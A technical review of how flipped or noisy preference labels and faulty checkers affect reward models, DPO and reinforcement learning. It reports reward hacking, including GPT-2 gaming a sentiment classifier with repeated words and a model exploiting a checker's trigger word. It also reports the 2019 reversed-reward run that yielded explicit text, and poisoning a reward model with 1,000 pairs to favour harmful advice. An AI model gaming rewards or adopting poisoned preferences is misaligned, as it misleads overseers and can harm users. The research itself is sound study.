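Im and Li first tested the theorem on simulated embeddings with 512 dimensions. They drew two clusters with central directions 120° apart, flipped the labels at rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.025, and trained a linear model for ten passes over the data. They repeated each setting 100 times and measured accuracy on 2,000 new points. In one set of runs, they fixed the number of training labels at 2,000 and varied γ from 1/8 to 2. In another, they fixed γ at 1/2 and used 200, 600 or 2,000 labels.

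Accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates and then in a roughly straight line towards one half. Tight clusters and larger datasets kept accuracy high at larger flip rates. In a rough calculation that assumes the model keeps its initial direction, a model trained on 2,000 labels with γ = 1/8 ranks about 87% of new comparisons correctly without flips, 83% at ε = 0.25 and 70% at ε = 0.4. With γ = 1/2, it still ranks more than 99% correctly at ε = 0.4, so nearly all of the loss comes between ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.5.

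The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, since an angle of 120° between the clusters gives cos φ = 0.5. It therefore can't confirm the bound, but it does show that the predicted pattern appears well outside the conditions Im and Li assumed in their proof.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that someone with a given trait would or would not make. They chose these over HH, which they consider too noisy, so that the labels would be cleaner before they injected flips (reversed labels on purpose at a known rate). The two traits are a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate and instead reason about what the other would do. The average embeddings of positive and negative statements are further apart in the acausal trade dataset than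 in the safety precautions dataset.

This time Im and Li trained all of the model's parameters, so the embeddings could change. They raised the flip rate in steps of 0.05, used 90% of each dataset for training, and averaged ten runs for each of the three losses. Training was short, but the paper's text lists one pass over the data and its table of settings lists two.

The curves resembled the simulated ones. On acausal trades, accuracy held until a higher flip rate, then dropped more steeply because it had further to fall over a shorter range. On safety precautions, the straight-line decline began at a lower flip rate. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

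The simulation gives stronger evidence than the persona datasets that separation causes the difference, because Im and Li varied one property of the clusters at a time. Two persona datasets can differ in many ways, such as how varied the statements are or how much the model has already learned about the trait. Still, Im and Li suggest measuring how well the embeddings separate the two kinds of example before training. Ordinary training may tolerate a high flip rate if the two kinds are well separated, but a method designed for flips is worth considering if they overlap. This check would be harder for open-ended answers, because there would not be two fixed answers that divide the prompts into two groups.

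### When close calls flip more often

Besides uniform flips, Im and Li analysed noise that depends on Δ, the true difference in reward between the two answers. The chance that a label favours the better answer is σ(Δ/ω), which is the Bradley-Terry model when ω = 1. A smaller ω makes annotators more consistent, and a very large ω makes them choose almost at random.

The probability that a label favors the worse answer is σ(−Δ/ω), which is below one half whenever the two answers differ in quality. This uncertainty can weaken a preference almost to nothing, but it can't reverse one. If a model learns the opposite of what people want, the cause must be something other than difficult comparisons.

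At the same average rate, these flips should also do less damage than uniform ones. They fall mostly on prompts near the boundary between the clusters, whose embeddings contribute least to the direction the model learns. The embeddings that contribute most are far from the boundary and keep nearly all their correct labels. Im and Li prove a version of their theorem for this case, with an extra term of order 1/d in the distance from one half. They consider the term negligible for Llama, where d is 4,096.

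To create such labels for the persona datasets, they trained a linear classifier on Llama's embeddings and used its output as the true reward. They then chose ω to give the same average flip rates as before. An average of 25% required ω = 4.8 for safety precautions and ω = 26 for acausal trades. Since the flip rate depends only on the ratio Δ/ω, the classifier's margins must be roughly five times as large on acausal trades as on safety precautions. Accuracy followed much the same pattern as with uniform flips.

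*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports a similar result from a larger experiment on reward learning. With labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, the trend across model sizes was the same as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly less tight. The paper's theory predicts that trend under noise only when there are more comparisons than the noiseless case requires, so that the contrary labels average out.

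### Longer training, new data and chosen flips

The theorem stops applying if training continues until the loss is close to its minimum. By then the model has learned large margins, so flipped labels have the most weight, and a network with enough capacity can memorise them. Im and Li note that earlier studies found noise especially harmful at the minimum of the loss. Their own result therefore supports stopping early when the flip rate is high, but it doesn't establish how many steps are safe for a whole network.

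It also assumes a fixed dataset. In online learning, annotators judge answers the model writes during training, so early flips can change which comparisons they see later. Im and Li leave that case open, along with losses designed to resist flips.

Flips chosen by an attacker can be harder to learn from than random flips, depending on how much the attacker controls. Diochnos describes a mild version in which the attacker gets the opportunity to flip a label with probability ε and can choose whether to do so. Learning from these flips takes no more labels than learning from random flips, because declining to flip a label leaves it correct, so no comparison has a flip probability above ε.

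The guarantee no longer holds when attackers can choose which examples to corrupt. Diochnos gives an example in which corrupting a modest number of examples makes the learner pick a very bad model. Attackers who can replace the example as well as its label need to corrupt even fewer. Once they can replace a share a/(1 + a) of the data, no method can guarantee a true error rate below a. For a target of 5%, that share is 4.8%, about a tenth of the share of labels that uniform flipping would have to change to erase a preference.

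Finally, the theorem and the experiments are about how well a model ranks two given answers. The text it writes can get worse under injected flips even while its rankings stay mostly correct.

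## Injected flips: why rankings survive when generated text gets worse

Two studies from 2024 injected flips into preference data, with results that seem to conflict. One found that reward models still ranked answers well with 30% of their training labels reversed. The other found that raising the flip rate by ten percentage points could lower a language model's win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to a reference answer) by 30 points.

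### Two experiments from 2024

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets: HH, UltraFeedback (where language models wrote both the answers and the labels), LMSYS chatbot arena votes, and SafeRLHF. They flipped each training label with a fixed probability, then tested the models on held-out labels and on RewardBench. They report that accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. The table gives accuracy at a 30% injected flip rate as a share of peak accuracy.

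| Base model | HH | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Reporting accuracy as a share of its peak makes the losses look small, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If the peak is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of it, and a model that keeps 90% of it has lost about a third of its lead over guessing. With that peak, the 78.9% for Llama 2 on HH would mean an accuracy of only 55%. On RewardBench, accuracy on the chat and safety comparisons held up until about 40% of labels were flipped, but most of the models were too weak on the harder chat and reasoning comparisons for flips to make a visible difference.

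Flips did make the models less confident, moving the predicted probability that the better answer wins towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose. Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of an outcome and how often it happens. For Llama 2 chat trained on UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate. The drop isn't a useful improvement, because the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and flips happened to push its predictions in the right direction. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts the average label has no calibration error but can't rank anything.

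Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied generated text instead. They used DPO to train T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The starting model generated eight answers to each prompt, and they grouped these into four pairs. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters both to label the pairs and to evaluate the results. This made its preferences the ground truth, so the injected flip rate was the total flip rate.

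They tried flip rates from 5% to 50% and measured the trained model's win rate against the starting model. Below 30%, raising the flip rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at a 45% flip rate, but less than half at 50%. Errors that fell mostly on close pairs did about as much damage as uniform flips at the same rate, which matches what Im and Li found for rankings.

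Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in reward helped when the errors were on close pairs, even when it discarded over half of the data. It didn't help when the flips were uniform, because the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The 30-point loss occurs only at flip rates above 40%, where the rankings in the other study were also deteriorating. In both studies, performance falls slowly at first and then steeply as the flip rate rises. This doesn't explain why generated text might get worse at flip rates where rankings are still mostly right.

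### Why text depends on the size of the margin

A ranking depends only on the sign of the margin, and uniform flips at a rate below one half shrink margins without changing their sign. The text a model writes also depends on the size of the margins. DPO's margin is β times a difference in log-probabilities, so a margin of m multiplies the odds of writing response A rather than response B by exp(m/β).

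Gao and colleagues set β to 0.5, and every unflipped label in their experiment favoured the better answer. With unlimited data and training, the margin would settle at ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the flip rate. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers.

| Flip rate ε | Margin | Chance of writing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 94% |
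| 0.3 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 69% |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

The model ranks the pair correctly in every row except the last, but its chance of writing the better answer drops by 5 points between ε = 0.1 and 0.2, and by 19 points between 0.4 and 0.5. The measured win rates also fell slowly at first and then faster. The calculation is only a sketch, since a real model can generate many more than two answers and training usually stops before its margins settle.

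The problem remains even if the model always chooses its most likely answer. If the starting model writes the worse answer ten times as often as the better one, training has to multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse by more than ten to make the better one more likely. With β = 0.5, that requires a flip rate below about 24%.

The calculation also predicts that a larger β makes flips more harmful, because it keeps the model closer to where it started. At ε = 0.4, raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance of the better answer from 69% to 60%. Gao and colleagues found that a larger β failed to protect against flips and sometimes made the text worse. This fits the prediction, though a larger β can also hold back a model trained on perfect labels.

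*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives better evidence without injecting any flips. It tests conservative DPO, which trains on graded labels. If a label gives A a 70% chance of being better, the loss weights A's side by 0.7 and B's side by 0.3. This equals the average loss of ordinary DPO over many copies of the pair with 30% of them flipped. The margin therefore shrinks as it would under flips, but the model has no individual flipped labels to memorise.

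On a dataset of plans for everyday tasks, conservative DPO predicted preferences more accurately on average than ordinary DPO but wrote worse plans. Its plans beat those of PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, in 76% of comparisons, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. Against GPT-4's plans, the figures were 36% and 66%. A model can therefore rank responses more accurately and still generate worse text, and small margins are a plausible reason.

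### Correcting the Dr. DPO results for errors already in HH

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, measured both rankings and text for the same models. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH for one pass over the data, with injected rates of up to 40%. They compared ordinary DPO with their own method, Dr. DPO, whose loss is

L = −β′ log mean[ σ(margin)^(1/β′) ],

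where the mean is over the labels in a batch. Compared with DPO, this multiplies each label's weight by a factor proportional to σ(margin)^(1/β′), which is small when the model disputes the label. At a correctly learned margin of 3, where ordinary DPO gives a flipped label about twenty times the weight of a correct one, the factor cancels that advantage: at the default setting, β′ = 1, Dr. DPO gives the two equal weight. A smaller β′ favours the correct label, and a very large β′ turns the method back into DPO.

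With ordinary DPO, accuracy on held-out labels fell from 63.63% without injected flips to 55.23% with 40% injected flips. Errors already in HH affect the interpretation of both the injected rate and the accuracy. A commonly quoted figure is that 25% of HH labels are wrong, but the evidence for plain mistakes is much weaker than that figure suggests.

The labels called "0% flipped" already had a flip rate of 25%. Flipping 40% of them, independently of the existing errors, raises the total flip rate, ε, to 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 45%. The remaining signal, 1 − 2ε, falls from 0.5 to 0.1 between the two runs.

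The test labels also contain flips. If a model's errors are independent of those in the labels, Diochnos's formula for disagreement with flipped labels gives a measured accuracy of 0.25 + 0.5a, where a is the share of pairs the model gets right. A model that is right 77% of the time therefore scores about 63.5%, and a perfect one scores 75%. Solving for a gives the implied accuracies below.

| Injected rate | Total flip rate | DPO, measured | DPO, implied | Dr. DPO, measured | Dr. DPO, implied |
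|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 63.63% | 77.3% | 66.22% | 82.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 62.27% | 74.5% | 65.38% | 80.8% |
| 20% | 35% | 61.28% | 72.6% | 64.19% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 40% | 58.54% | 67.1% | 62.65% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 45% | 55.23% | 60.5% | 58.83% | 67.7% |

The correction doubles every difference, so DPO's loss of 8.4 points becomes 16.8. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If only 10% of HH's labels are wrong, the total flip rate in the last row is 42%, and DPO's implied accuracy falls from 67% to 57%. The implied figures are also too high if the model has learned the annotators' habits, such as preferring answers with invented links, because its choices will then match some of the wrong test labels.

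DPO's rankings held up at an injected flip rate of 20%, where it lost 17% of its lead over random guessing, but not really at 40%, where it lost 62%. These percentages don't depend on the error rate in the test labels.

The text results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in HH, DPO's win rate fell from 54.36% to 49.00% with 40% injected flips. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0.7, which controls randomness, and the win rate was 48.30% without injected flips and 48.49% with them. The rankings got much worse while the text got slightly worse or didn't change, which is the opposite of the expected pattern. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.67% to 61.65% with 40% injected flips. Random flips contain no information about which answer is better, so the rise may be a side effect of slower learning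 or variation between runs.

Another measurement suggests that small margins can't be the whole explanation. At 40% injected flips, the DPO model had moved slightly further from its reference model than the Dr. DPO model had, with a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of 8.32 compared with 7.96. If DPO's text were worse only because small margins kept the model near its starting point, the DPO model should have moved less than the Dr. DPO model. Some of its movement was probably in unhelpful directions.

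Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller model to write positive film reviews. Flips did slow this model's movement away from the reference model, as the margin explanation predicts. If smaller margins were the only problem, lowering β should have made up for them, but at 40% flips it didn't restore the performance reached with clean labels.

### Do models memorise the flips?

Memorisation could explain the unhelpful movement, since flipped labels have the most weight once margins are large. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this indirectly in *ROPO* with two 7-billion-parameter models. They reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets, then had GPT-4 compare the models' text with an older OpenAI model's output for UltraFeedback and Alpaca, and with the dataset's preferred summaries for Reddit.

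| Model and dataset | DPO win rate, no injected flips | 20% injected | 40% injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral, Reddit summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama 2, Reddit summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

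(The 90.6% is the published score of another group's model, so the drop in the first row may partly reflect differences in training.)

Injecting 40% flips lowered scores by between 4 and 8 points on the two dialogue datasets, and by 13 and 22 points on the summaries. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarising is more sensitive to flips because it is a more objective task. In their introduction, they cite a 30-point drop from a ten-point increase in flips as an example of how harmful noise can be, but none of their own results show a drop nearly that steep.

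The effect of longer training is consistent with memorisation. On the Reddit summaries without injected flips, Llama 2's win rate rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two. With 20% injected flips, it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. The DPO losses on flipped and correct labels also became more alike during training, as they would if the model were learning to fit both. However, the researchers replaced the reference model after the first pass, which reset every margin to zero and could by itself have made the losses more alike.

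Memorisation doesn't explain why flipped labels would harm generated text more than rankings. A reward model can also memorise flips, which should make its rankings of new pairs worse. The idea that memorised flips do more harm to text is a conjecture. A direct test would be to train a reward model and a language model on the same flipped labels, then track rankings and text quality as training continues.

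Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, reduces the weight of labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, removes the pairs with the highest losses and adds new ones. At 40% injected flips it lost less than 4 points on every dataset, and its win rate on the summaries was 75.8% with Mistral and 79.2% with Llama 2. Part of its loss function partly explains these results. When the flip rate is below one half, that part is minimized by making the margin as large as possible in favour of the answer chosen in most labels. Flips therefore don't shrink the margin, but the model no longer learns whether a preference is strong or weak.

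### Tests on newer models

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, repeated such tests on newer models. Their method uses the model's margin to decide whether to reinforce a label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. In one test they used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with injected flips, then compared the model's answers with those of a DPO model trained without injected flips. A win rate below 50% means the method did not make up for the flips.

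| Method | 5% injected | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

Dr. DPO's resistance to flips did not carry over from Pythia and HH to this model and dataset. The other two methods stayed ahead of the clean DPO model even with 30% of labels flipped. But the test has only 80 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 5.6 points before counting differences between training runs. Cho and colleagues trained DPO models on clean data with three random seeds and compared them with a fixed DPO model on these prompts. The win rate averaged 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so the rise at 20% in two of the rows is well within the variation between runs.

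They also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, but here the opponent was a DPO model trained on the same flipped labels. Averaged over three sets of prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate on Nectar was 50.0% without injected flips, 56.5% at 20% and 72.3% at 30%. On ORPO-mix it was 50.9%, 60.5% and 69.5%. Because the opponent gets worse as the flip rate rises, PLC-DPO's win rate can go up even while its own answers deteriorate.

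## Training on a reversed reward: a 2019 coding error and a 2026 analysis

In 2019 a team at OpenAI collected ordinary preference labels, trained a reward model on them, and then accidentally reversed the model's scores in the code. This had the same effect as a flip rate of one. The accident shows what happens when reinforcement learning optimises for the exact opposite of the labelled preferences.

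### Two sign errors in one training run

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In one task the model continued excerpts from books, and labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. After training on 5,000 of these choices with working code, the model produced continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

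Reinforcement learning maximised the reward model's score r minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference model:

R = r − β log(π / π₀).

A code change introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Training now favoured the continuations that labellers would like least. The labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive, and the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

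Ziegler and colleagues remark that reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text. This makes sense if the reversal applies to the whole of R. Training then maximises −r + β log(π / π₀), which pays the model for writing text that the original model would almost never write, and nearly all such text is gibberish. But if the penalty inside R already has the wrong sign, reversing the whole expression puts it right again:

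−(r + β log(π / π₀)) = −r − β log(π / π₀).

Neither published account includes the faulty code, but this reading fits both. The penalty still kept the model's output close to natural English, while the reward pushed it towards the worst content. In a separate run without the penalty, the model got a near-perfect score from an automatic sentiment classifier by writing strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

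The researchers were asleep during the faulty run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests letting any labeller halt a training run that is going wrong, modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. This would work only if labellers saw the model's output during the run, as they did in some of the team's other experiments. Collecting more labels wouldn't have helped, because the code would have reversed whatever the reward model learned from them.

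### Why a reversed reward does more damage than noise

If every label in a set of two-way comparisons is flipped, the reward model learns −r instead of r. The reversed score contains exactly as much information as the correct one because of the mirror symmetry in preference learning. Successive updates push the model in the same direction, so their effects add up. Ziegler's labellers chose the best of four, so the 2019 error only approximately matches a flip rate of one.

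If the reward is pure noise, it is unrelated to the quality of an answer, so successive updates mostly cancel. Consistent updates move a model a distance proportional to their number, while random updates of the same size move it a distance proportional to about the square root of their number. After 10,000 updates, the consistent ones will have moved the model about 100 times as far. Random drift would also not be expected to lead to explicit text in particular, whereas minimising r would.

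This happened even though the original labels were noisy. In the sentiment task, two labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The labels were still good enough to train a good model, so they were also good enough to train a thoroughly bad one when the reward was reversed.

Newer models learn a reversed objective just as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Nearly all the models eventually earned close to the maximum reward, and those trained to give wrong answers grew more misaligned as training continued.

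### A checker that is sometimes wrong

Between a correct reward and a fully reversed one lies a whole range of partly wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed that range for a different kind of training, in which a language model writes answers and an automatic checker marks each one 1 or 0. For code, the checker is usually a set of tests. Two numbers describe its reliability:

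- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of good answers that it accepts
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of bad answers that it accepts.

Their difference is J = TPR − FPR. A perfect checker has J = 1, one that ignores quality has J = 0, and one that accepts only bad answers has J = −1. If the checker errs at the same rate ε on good and bad answers, then TPR = 1 − ε and FPR = ε, so

J = 1 − 2ε.

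This is the factor by which uniform flips shrink a recorded preference.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each mark with the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. Answers above the average become more likely. A good answer earns TPR on average and a bad one earns FPR, so good answers have an average lead of J. In the simplest version of the analysis, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, the share b of bad answers changes at the rate

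db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether b rises or falls. When J is above zero, b falls towards zero and the model learns. When J is zero, b does not change systematically. When J is below zero, b rises towards one, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning.

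In the 2026 analysis, a noisy checker with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, and training takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The paper prints the ratio of speeds upside down, but its worked example uses the correct ratio. The paper's equation gives a factor of two only when about half of the answers are bad. With symmetric errors of 25% and only 1% of answers bad, the equation makes learning about nine times slower than with a perfect checker, because σ no longer shrinks as the answers improve. Removing the last few errors could therefore take far more than twice as many steps.

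### What happened in the coding experiments

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using a group of eight answers per problem. They treated the test results as the true labels and flipped them at random at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. Each accuracy below is an average over five runs on 594 held-out problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

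| Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the equation predicts. A checker with J = −0.1, equivalent to a symmetric error rate of 55%, is only slightly worse than a coin toss, yet training with it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

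That collapse was much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, J = −0.1 should move the model about a third as fast as the weaker of the two J = 0.3 settings. Instead, accuracy fell by 12.6 points at J = −0.1 and rose by 1.8 points at the weaker J = 0.3 setting. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, which get no reward if they hit the length limit, and that this pushes J down further. Breaking a program is also probably easier than fixing one, which the equation doesn't capture.

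The claim about final accuracy remains open. The runs with J above zero were still at different accuracies when they stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where longer runs would end.

At J = 0.3, wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones. Rad and colleagues link this to their result on the last stage of training, but that result favours the opposite order, since learning in that stage is fastest when the checker never rejects a good answer. The early stage explains the difference better. While most answers are bad, a checker that rejects nearly everything gives marks with a small σ, so learning is about 2.3 times as fast according to the equation. The order may not hold elsewhere. In the unit-test experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model scored 0.896 when 50% of good answers were rejected and 5% of bad ones accepted,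 and 0.878 with the rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the model scored 0.860 with more good answers rejected and 0.886 with more bad ones accepted. These are mostly single runs, and the paper does not conclude from them that either kind of error is generally preferable.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. It failed to learn at 50%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee learning in practice.

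Using J also requires assuming that errors are random among good answers and among bad ones. If the checker has a weakness the model can exploit, the error rate rises during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded the trigger word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

### Does a random reward really change nothing?

Several studies have found that Qwen models improve at mathematics even when rewards are assigned by coin toss. Gupta and Joshi cite a gain of 21.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Training should not produce such gains when J is zero.

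Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the result to the test problems, which the model had probably seen before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved it, random rewards gave unstable training with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse quickly.

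They attribute the earlier gains to GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability, typically 20% either way. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. Random updates therefore tend to make likely tokens more likely, including those in memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi note that other researchers consider this effect too small to matter.

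Memorised tests may be only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the string, so training can bring out abilities that the prompt already evokes. A reward with J = 0 provides no information about which answers are correct, but training on it can still improve the model for other reasons.

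### From checkers to preference labels

A checker marks one answer at a time, but its marks can also be used to compare two answers, as a preference label does. If it marks one good answer and one bad answer independently, it ranks them correctly with probability TPR × (1 − FPR), ranks them backwards with probability FPR × (1 − TPR), and otherwise gives a tie. The first probability minus the second is TPR − FPR, which is J. For preference labels with flip rate ε and no ties, the same difference is (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε, so J and 1 − 2ε measure the same thing.

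Unlike a lenient checker, which can accept too many answers of every kind, a comparison always has one winner. A flipped label therefore promotes the worse answer and demotes the better one at once, so the distinction between false positives and false negatives doesn't apply to preference labels.

Noise in preference labels also acts differently from noise in the coding experiments, where each new answer got its own random error and the errors averaged out over training. Preference labels are usually a fixed set, and a reward model trained on a finite set of purely random labels will pick up some accidental pattern instead of giving every answer the same score. Reinforcement learning then consistently rewards that pattern, so the language model may move steadily in an arbitrary direction instead of drifting. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores to a variance of one, which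 would make this worse near ε = ½ by magnifying whatever small differences the model has learned.

A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the damage from a reversed signal. When Rad and colleagues add this penalty to their equation, a negative J no longer drives the share of bad answers to 100%. The share instead settles above the reference model's, at a level that depends on the penalty's weight, β. The penalty also limits the effect of a reversed preference. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and the reference model writes each equally often. With the reward reversed, the best policy under the penalty writes B 99% of the time at β = 0.5 and 75% of the time at β = 2.

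But a penalty weak enough to allow useful training can also allow terrible output. In their ordinary sentiment runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to allow a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model. If a model writes only one kind of text but otherwise writes like the reference model, its divergence is ln(1/P), where P is how often the reference model writes that kind of text. A divergence of 10 therefore lets a model always write a kind of text that the reference model produces once in 22,000 samples. If the faulty run allowed a similar divergence, its model could have learned to write only explicit passages without becoming less fluent.

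Reversing the labels themselves can have a similar effect on a reward model. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took a strong public reward model, built on 26 million preference pairs, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs that labelled harmful medical or financial advice as the better answer. The original model never scored the harmful answer higher in their test pairs, but the retrained model did so in 86% to 97% of pairs from seven fields outside the one it had trained on. A version trained instead on 1,000 pairs that favoured the politer of two sound answers scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of pairs.

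DPO on the same reversed pairs had less effect. The Llama model's preference for harmful answers, measured by how likely it was to write them, rose from 25% to about 70%, and the Qwen model's from 23% to about 30%. Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model against the reversed reward models, so the evidence that a reversed score leads to bad text comes from elsewhere, such as the 2019 accident. The reversal was also hard to detect from the reward model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test. That score fell from 83.8% to about 79%, still above that of a different, unaltered public reward model.

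## Robust DPO: correcting for a known flip rate

If every label is flipped with the same probability ε, the flips multiply a preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, so a developer who knows ε can divide by that factor to correct for them. In 2024 Chowdhury and colleagues built this division into the DPO loss. They assume that ε is the same for every label, below one half, and known to the developer. Many later corrections start from their paper.

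### Three losses for flipped labels

Let m be DPO's margin in favour of the recorded winner, and L(m) = −log σ(m) the ordinary DPO loss. If the label were reversed, the loss would be L(−m), which equals L(m) + m. There are three obvious ways to bring the flip rate into the loss:

- mixture loss: −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]
- conservative DPO: (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)
- robust DPO, or rDPO: [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

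The mixture loss applies the flip formula to the model's prediction of what people truly prefer. This gives the chance of the recorded label, which training maximises.

Chowdhury and colleagues credit conservative DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that replaces a label of 1 with a value like 0.9 so that a network doesn't become overconfident. Chowdhury and colleagues also show that its loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss.

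Conservative DPO and rDPO change the ordinary DPO loss in opposite directions, although their formulas look similar. Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, the conservative DPO loss equals L(m) + εm, which penalises a large margin, while the rDPO loss equals L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε), which rewards a large margin.

Under conservative DPO, a label raises its own margin m only until σ(m) = 1 − ε, and pushes it back down beyond that point. The threshold is m = ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 0.85 at ε = 0.3. This limits the harm when a network memorises flipped labels, but it doesn't correct for them. The flips have already multiplied the preference probability's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2ε, and the smoothing multiplies it by the same factor again. At a flip rate of 0.3, a preference that truly holds 90% of the time should have a margin of 2.20, but ordinary DPO learns 0.66 and conservative DPO learns 0.26.

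### Why rDPO is right on average

Suppose A is truly the better answer and the model favours it by m. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the label is flipped, and L(m) and L(−m) change places. In the average, the two L(−m) terms cancel, and L(m) has the coefficient

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1.

The combination is therefore unbiased, meaning that its expected value on flipped labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. This holds for any form of L, so the same combination works for reward models and for losses such as IPO's and SLiC's.

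The table works this out for a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.3.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.727 |
| Mixture | 0.427 | 1.056 | 0.616 |
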